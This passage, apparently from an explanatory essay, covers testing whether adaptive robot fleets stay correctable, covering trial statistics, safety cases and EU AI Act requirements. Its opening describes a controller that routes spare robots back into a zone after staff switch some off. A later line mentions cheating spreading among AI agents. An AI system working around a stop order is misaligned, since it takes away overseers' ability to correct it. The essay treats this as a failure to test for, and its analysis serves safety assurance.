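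Adaptation can even undo a correction. Suppose staff find a chemical spill and switch off three robots heading towards it. A controller designed only to keep up deliveries might treat the three as broken and send spare robots along the same route. The delivery rate would recover quickly, and the fleet would score well on most of the metrics described so far.

A criterion therefore also has to specify which behaviour must stop when someone intervenes. For the hospital, it could require every robot to leave a closed zone within a minute of a stop order and stay out until staff lift the order. Here a quick return to the old behaviour is a failure. The tester should include trials in which the order reaches only some of the robots. The tester should also keep watching for a while, since interventions in complex systems can take time to show any effect, as McDermid and colleagues note. They also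 cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots found it extremely difficult to override an automatic flight-control system.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, advise designers to limit self-adaptation where a person is supposed to step in, so that the person and the machine don't work against each other. They think systems with less supervision may need more self-adaptation. That is reasonable, but the systems with the most freedom to adapt may then have the fewest people ready to correct them, so it is most important to test whether those systems can be corrected.

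### What 300 successful trials can show

Suppose the fleet goes through 300 simulated closures and meets the criterion every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

The limit is 0.99% for 300 trials, which just meets the hospital's requirement. It would be 9.5% for 30 trials, the number used for each result in the DCAS study.

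A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A fleet with half the permitted failure rate would fail this test 78% of the time. Allowing one failure makes good systems more likely to pass, but the tester then needs 473 trials for the same confidence. Under that test, the fleet in the last row would pass 92% of the time.

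A pass is weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. A fleet with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is slightly more likely than not to have passed at least once. A developer who makes trivial changes after each failure and reports only the final test could get an inadequate fleet approved without cheating in any trial. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to report every attempt.

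The 1% limit applies only to the system tested and the disturbances sampled. If the 300 trials are ten repeats of 30 scenarios, and the result depends only on the scenario, the tester has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. If the trials are instead split equally among ten kinds of disturbance, the limit for each kind is also 9.5%. Showing that the fleet fails less than 1% of the time for each kind would take about 3,000 trials in total.

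A gap in the changeload can matter even more. Suppose the changeload omits a disturbance that accounts for 5% of those in real use, and the fleet always fails when it occurs. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 6%,

although every trial was a success. Running more trials from the same changeload would never reveal the problem.

### After the system adapts

The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Suppose the fleet is updated every night, nobody checks the updates, and each one has a 1 in 200 chance of making the fleet unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe update within a year is then 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or 84%.

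Old trials may still count after an update. The tester can feed the recorded sensor readings to the new version and see where it acts differently. If it takes exactly the same actions in 280 of the 300 trials, those results are still valid, provided the rest of the simulation is unchanged. The tester only has to rerun the other 20. If the fleet passes them all, the new version has also completed 300 trials without a failure. This doesn't work if the fleet has learned from the test scenarios, because it may have become good at those scenarios and no others.

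Another approach is to test the learning process. The tester makes 300 copies of the fleet, gives each a different simulated month of work, and then closes a corridor. If no copy fails, the tester can be 95% confident that a fleet that has learned this way for a month will fail after a closure less than 1% of the time. The test takes 25 years of simulated work in total and provides no direct evidence about the second month.

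Operators can also restrict what the system may change. The fleet might be free to choose its routes but not its speed near patients. Burton and McDermid go further and would keep systems that can change their own goals out of safety-related work in open, changing surroundings. McDermid and colleagues want developers who improve a system with new data to make sure that behaviour that has already passed its tests remains safe.

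Very low failure rates are much harder to demonstrate. Burton and McDermid cite a target from European rules on automated driving of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one every ten million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without an event. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive nine hours a day would need three years. If the software changes every month, each version gets about 830,000 hours, enough to show only that its rate is below 36 times the target, even without an event. Simulation can supply more hours, but their value depends on how realistic the simulator is.

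### Thresholds and safety cases

Burton and McDermid conclude that failure rates are not enough by themselves, partly because a system and its surroundings change. They distinguish three sources of doubt:

- Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour is. For example, nobody may have decided whether the robots should stop or clear the corridor when a fire alarm sounds.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the system will perform, such as whether a laser scanner will detect a glass door.
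- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The simulated corridors might be wider than the real ones.

Repeated trials mainly reduce technical uncertainty. No number of simulated closures will settle what the robots should do in a fire.

A safety case deals with all three more directly. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions written down. For the hospital fleet, part of it might look like this:

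- **Claim:** the fleet meets the criterion in at least 99% of closures.
- **Evidence:** it completed 300 varied trials without a failure.
- **Assumption:** no more than two corridors close at once, as in the hospital's records for the past five years.
- **Reasons for a review:** a third corridor closes, or an update changes how the robots choose routes.

If building work closes three corridors, the 300 trials are still sound, but they are no longer enough to support the claim. A score of "99%" on a certificate would not show this. The University of York's SACE guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments includes a stage on operation outside the conditions the designers planned for.

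The framework in *Safer Complex Systems* can help reviewers find what a case has left out. It covers technical work, management and governance, and separates precautions taken during design from those taken during operation. Applied to the Tempe crash, it points reviewers to Uber's supervision of its operators and Arizona's oversight of testing as well as to the car. McDermid and colleagues present the framework as a first version. It suggests what to investigate but gives no rule for deciding when the precautions are sufficient.

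Fixed thresholds have advantages over arguments because anyone can check them, they allow a fair comparison between two products, and a developer can't reinterpret them after a bad result. A safety case depends on the judgement of its writers and reviewers, and writers who want approval may be too easily convinced by their own argument. For example, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 requires an argument that few enough unknown hazardous conditions remain, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit.

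It is probably best to use both thresholds for the results and an argument for why those thresholds and tests suit the intended use. One way to choose a threshold is the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If human porters deliver samples late in 2% of closures, the fleet must be late in no more than 2%, and 149 trials without a failure would be enough to show this. The fleet could meet that requirement overall and still leave one ward worse off, so the criterion would have to protect each ward separately.

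### Checking the case during operation

Burton and McDermid want companies and regulators to keep checking a safety case after approval because it can become outdated. If one manufacturer's cars exceed the target for accidents, the regulator works with that manufacturer, but if every manufacturer's cars do, the specification may be wrong and the regulator should consider changing the rules.

Counting accidents is a slow way to detect a problem. At the European target, a fleet that drives ten million hours a year averages one hazardous event a year. A regulator might intervene after three or more events in a year. If events occur independently, this rule would flag a fleet exactly on target in 8% of years and miss a fleet three times as dangerous in 42%.

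Frequent events give earlier warning than rare ones. If hospital staff normally step in to help robots 20 times a day, chance alone would rarely produce a day with 40. Burton and McDermid suggest monitoring such interventions, along with changes in the surroundings and in how often the system adapts. They admit that useful warning signs are hard to identify in advance. The surge in requests for remote help during the San Francisco blackout seems an obvious warning sign only in hindsight. A fall in interventions can be ambiguous, because staff may have stopped paying attention.

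### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Ways to achieve this include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

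Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a controller might send few robots to a distant ward, record few deliveries there, and then send even fewer. The rule doesn't obviously cover other problems with adaptation, such as a fleet that loses the ability to use the lifts after learning to use the loading bay, although the general duty to perform consistently presumably does.

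The article contains no failure rate, recovery time or list of disturbances. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its main terms. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, acknowledges the delay. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. The position in late 2026 is as follows:

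| Type of system | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which includes many robots | Through new rules under the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Through rules for the sector, which have to take them into account | Depends on those rules |

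Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the dates for the first two groups are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are unfinished. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to show compliance.

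The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety function to one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant only to make deliveries more efficient would not qualify, even though a fault in it could send robots to block a fire exit. Testers should still include such software in resilience tests.

Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that critics worry this gives companies a reason to launch risky systems early. It is also hard to decide when an adaptive system, which constantly changes itself, has changed its *design*.

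Until the standards arrive, companies may turn to checklists. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no check on whether the company has completed and recorded tests of robustness under difficult conditions. A "yes" is useful evidence that somebody ran the tests, but it doesn't show that the system did well in them.

### How much evidence to wait for

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend open-ended rules of this kind because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency in a complex system and regulators need room to respond to new information. They also observe that major AI frameworks, including the AI Act, don't specify what information should lead to a change in the rules, though they don't necessarily consider this a defect. Such vagueness seems harder to defend for an individual fleet, because its operator can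 decide in advance which events will trigger a review, and is more likely to choose them honestly before an accident than after one.

Regulators often set the threshold for intervening at conclusive evidence, but in a complex system that evidence may arrive after the harm has spread too far to contain. The published version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, mainly proposes acting on incomplete evidence when a risk could spread quickly through connected systems. For example, regulators might tighten a safety standard after interim results from a test for dangerous capabilities, before the final report. The paper recommends this because the harm from delay can multiply, while the drawbacks of early action often only add up.

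Suppose there are signs that a fault is spreading through a network of AI agents, and conclusive tests will take *d* days. Restricting the network costs 10 units a day. If the fault is real, it has done 1 unit of harm so far, and the total doubles every day unless someone restricts the network. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, restricting the network during the tests is worthwhile when

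*p* × (2ᵈ − 1) > 10 × *d*.

If the tests take seven days, *p* has to be above 55% to justify the restriction, but if they take ten days, 10% is enough. A longer wait for evidence therefore justifies acting on a weaker suspicion. If the harm grew by only 1 unit a day, the restriction would never be worth imposing, even if the fault were certain.

The usual objection to precaution is that it sacrifices the benefits of new technology for risks that may not be real. Kolt and colleagues answer it only for risks that spread rapidly, and they leave setting the thresholds to future work. Exponential growth also eventually stops. If the network is too small for the harm to exceed 100 units, a ten-day restriction sacrifices more in benefits than it could prevent in harm. Real growth may also be slower than doubling. In Vaid's networks, cheating grew by about 40% a round on average. A regulator deciding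 whether to act early therefore needs to estimate how likely the fault is to be real, how fast it spreads and how far it can go. Testers can estimate the speed and extent of the spread by planting the fault in simulated networks of different sizes.
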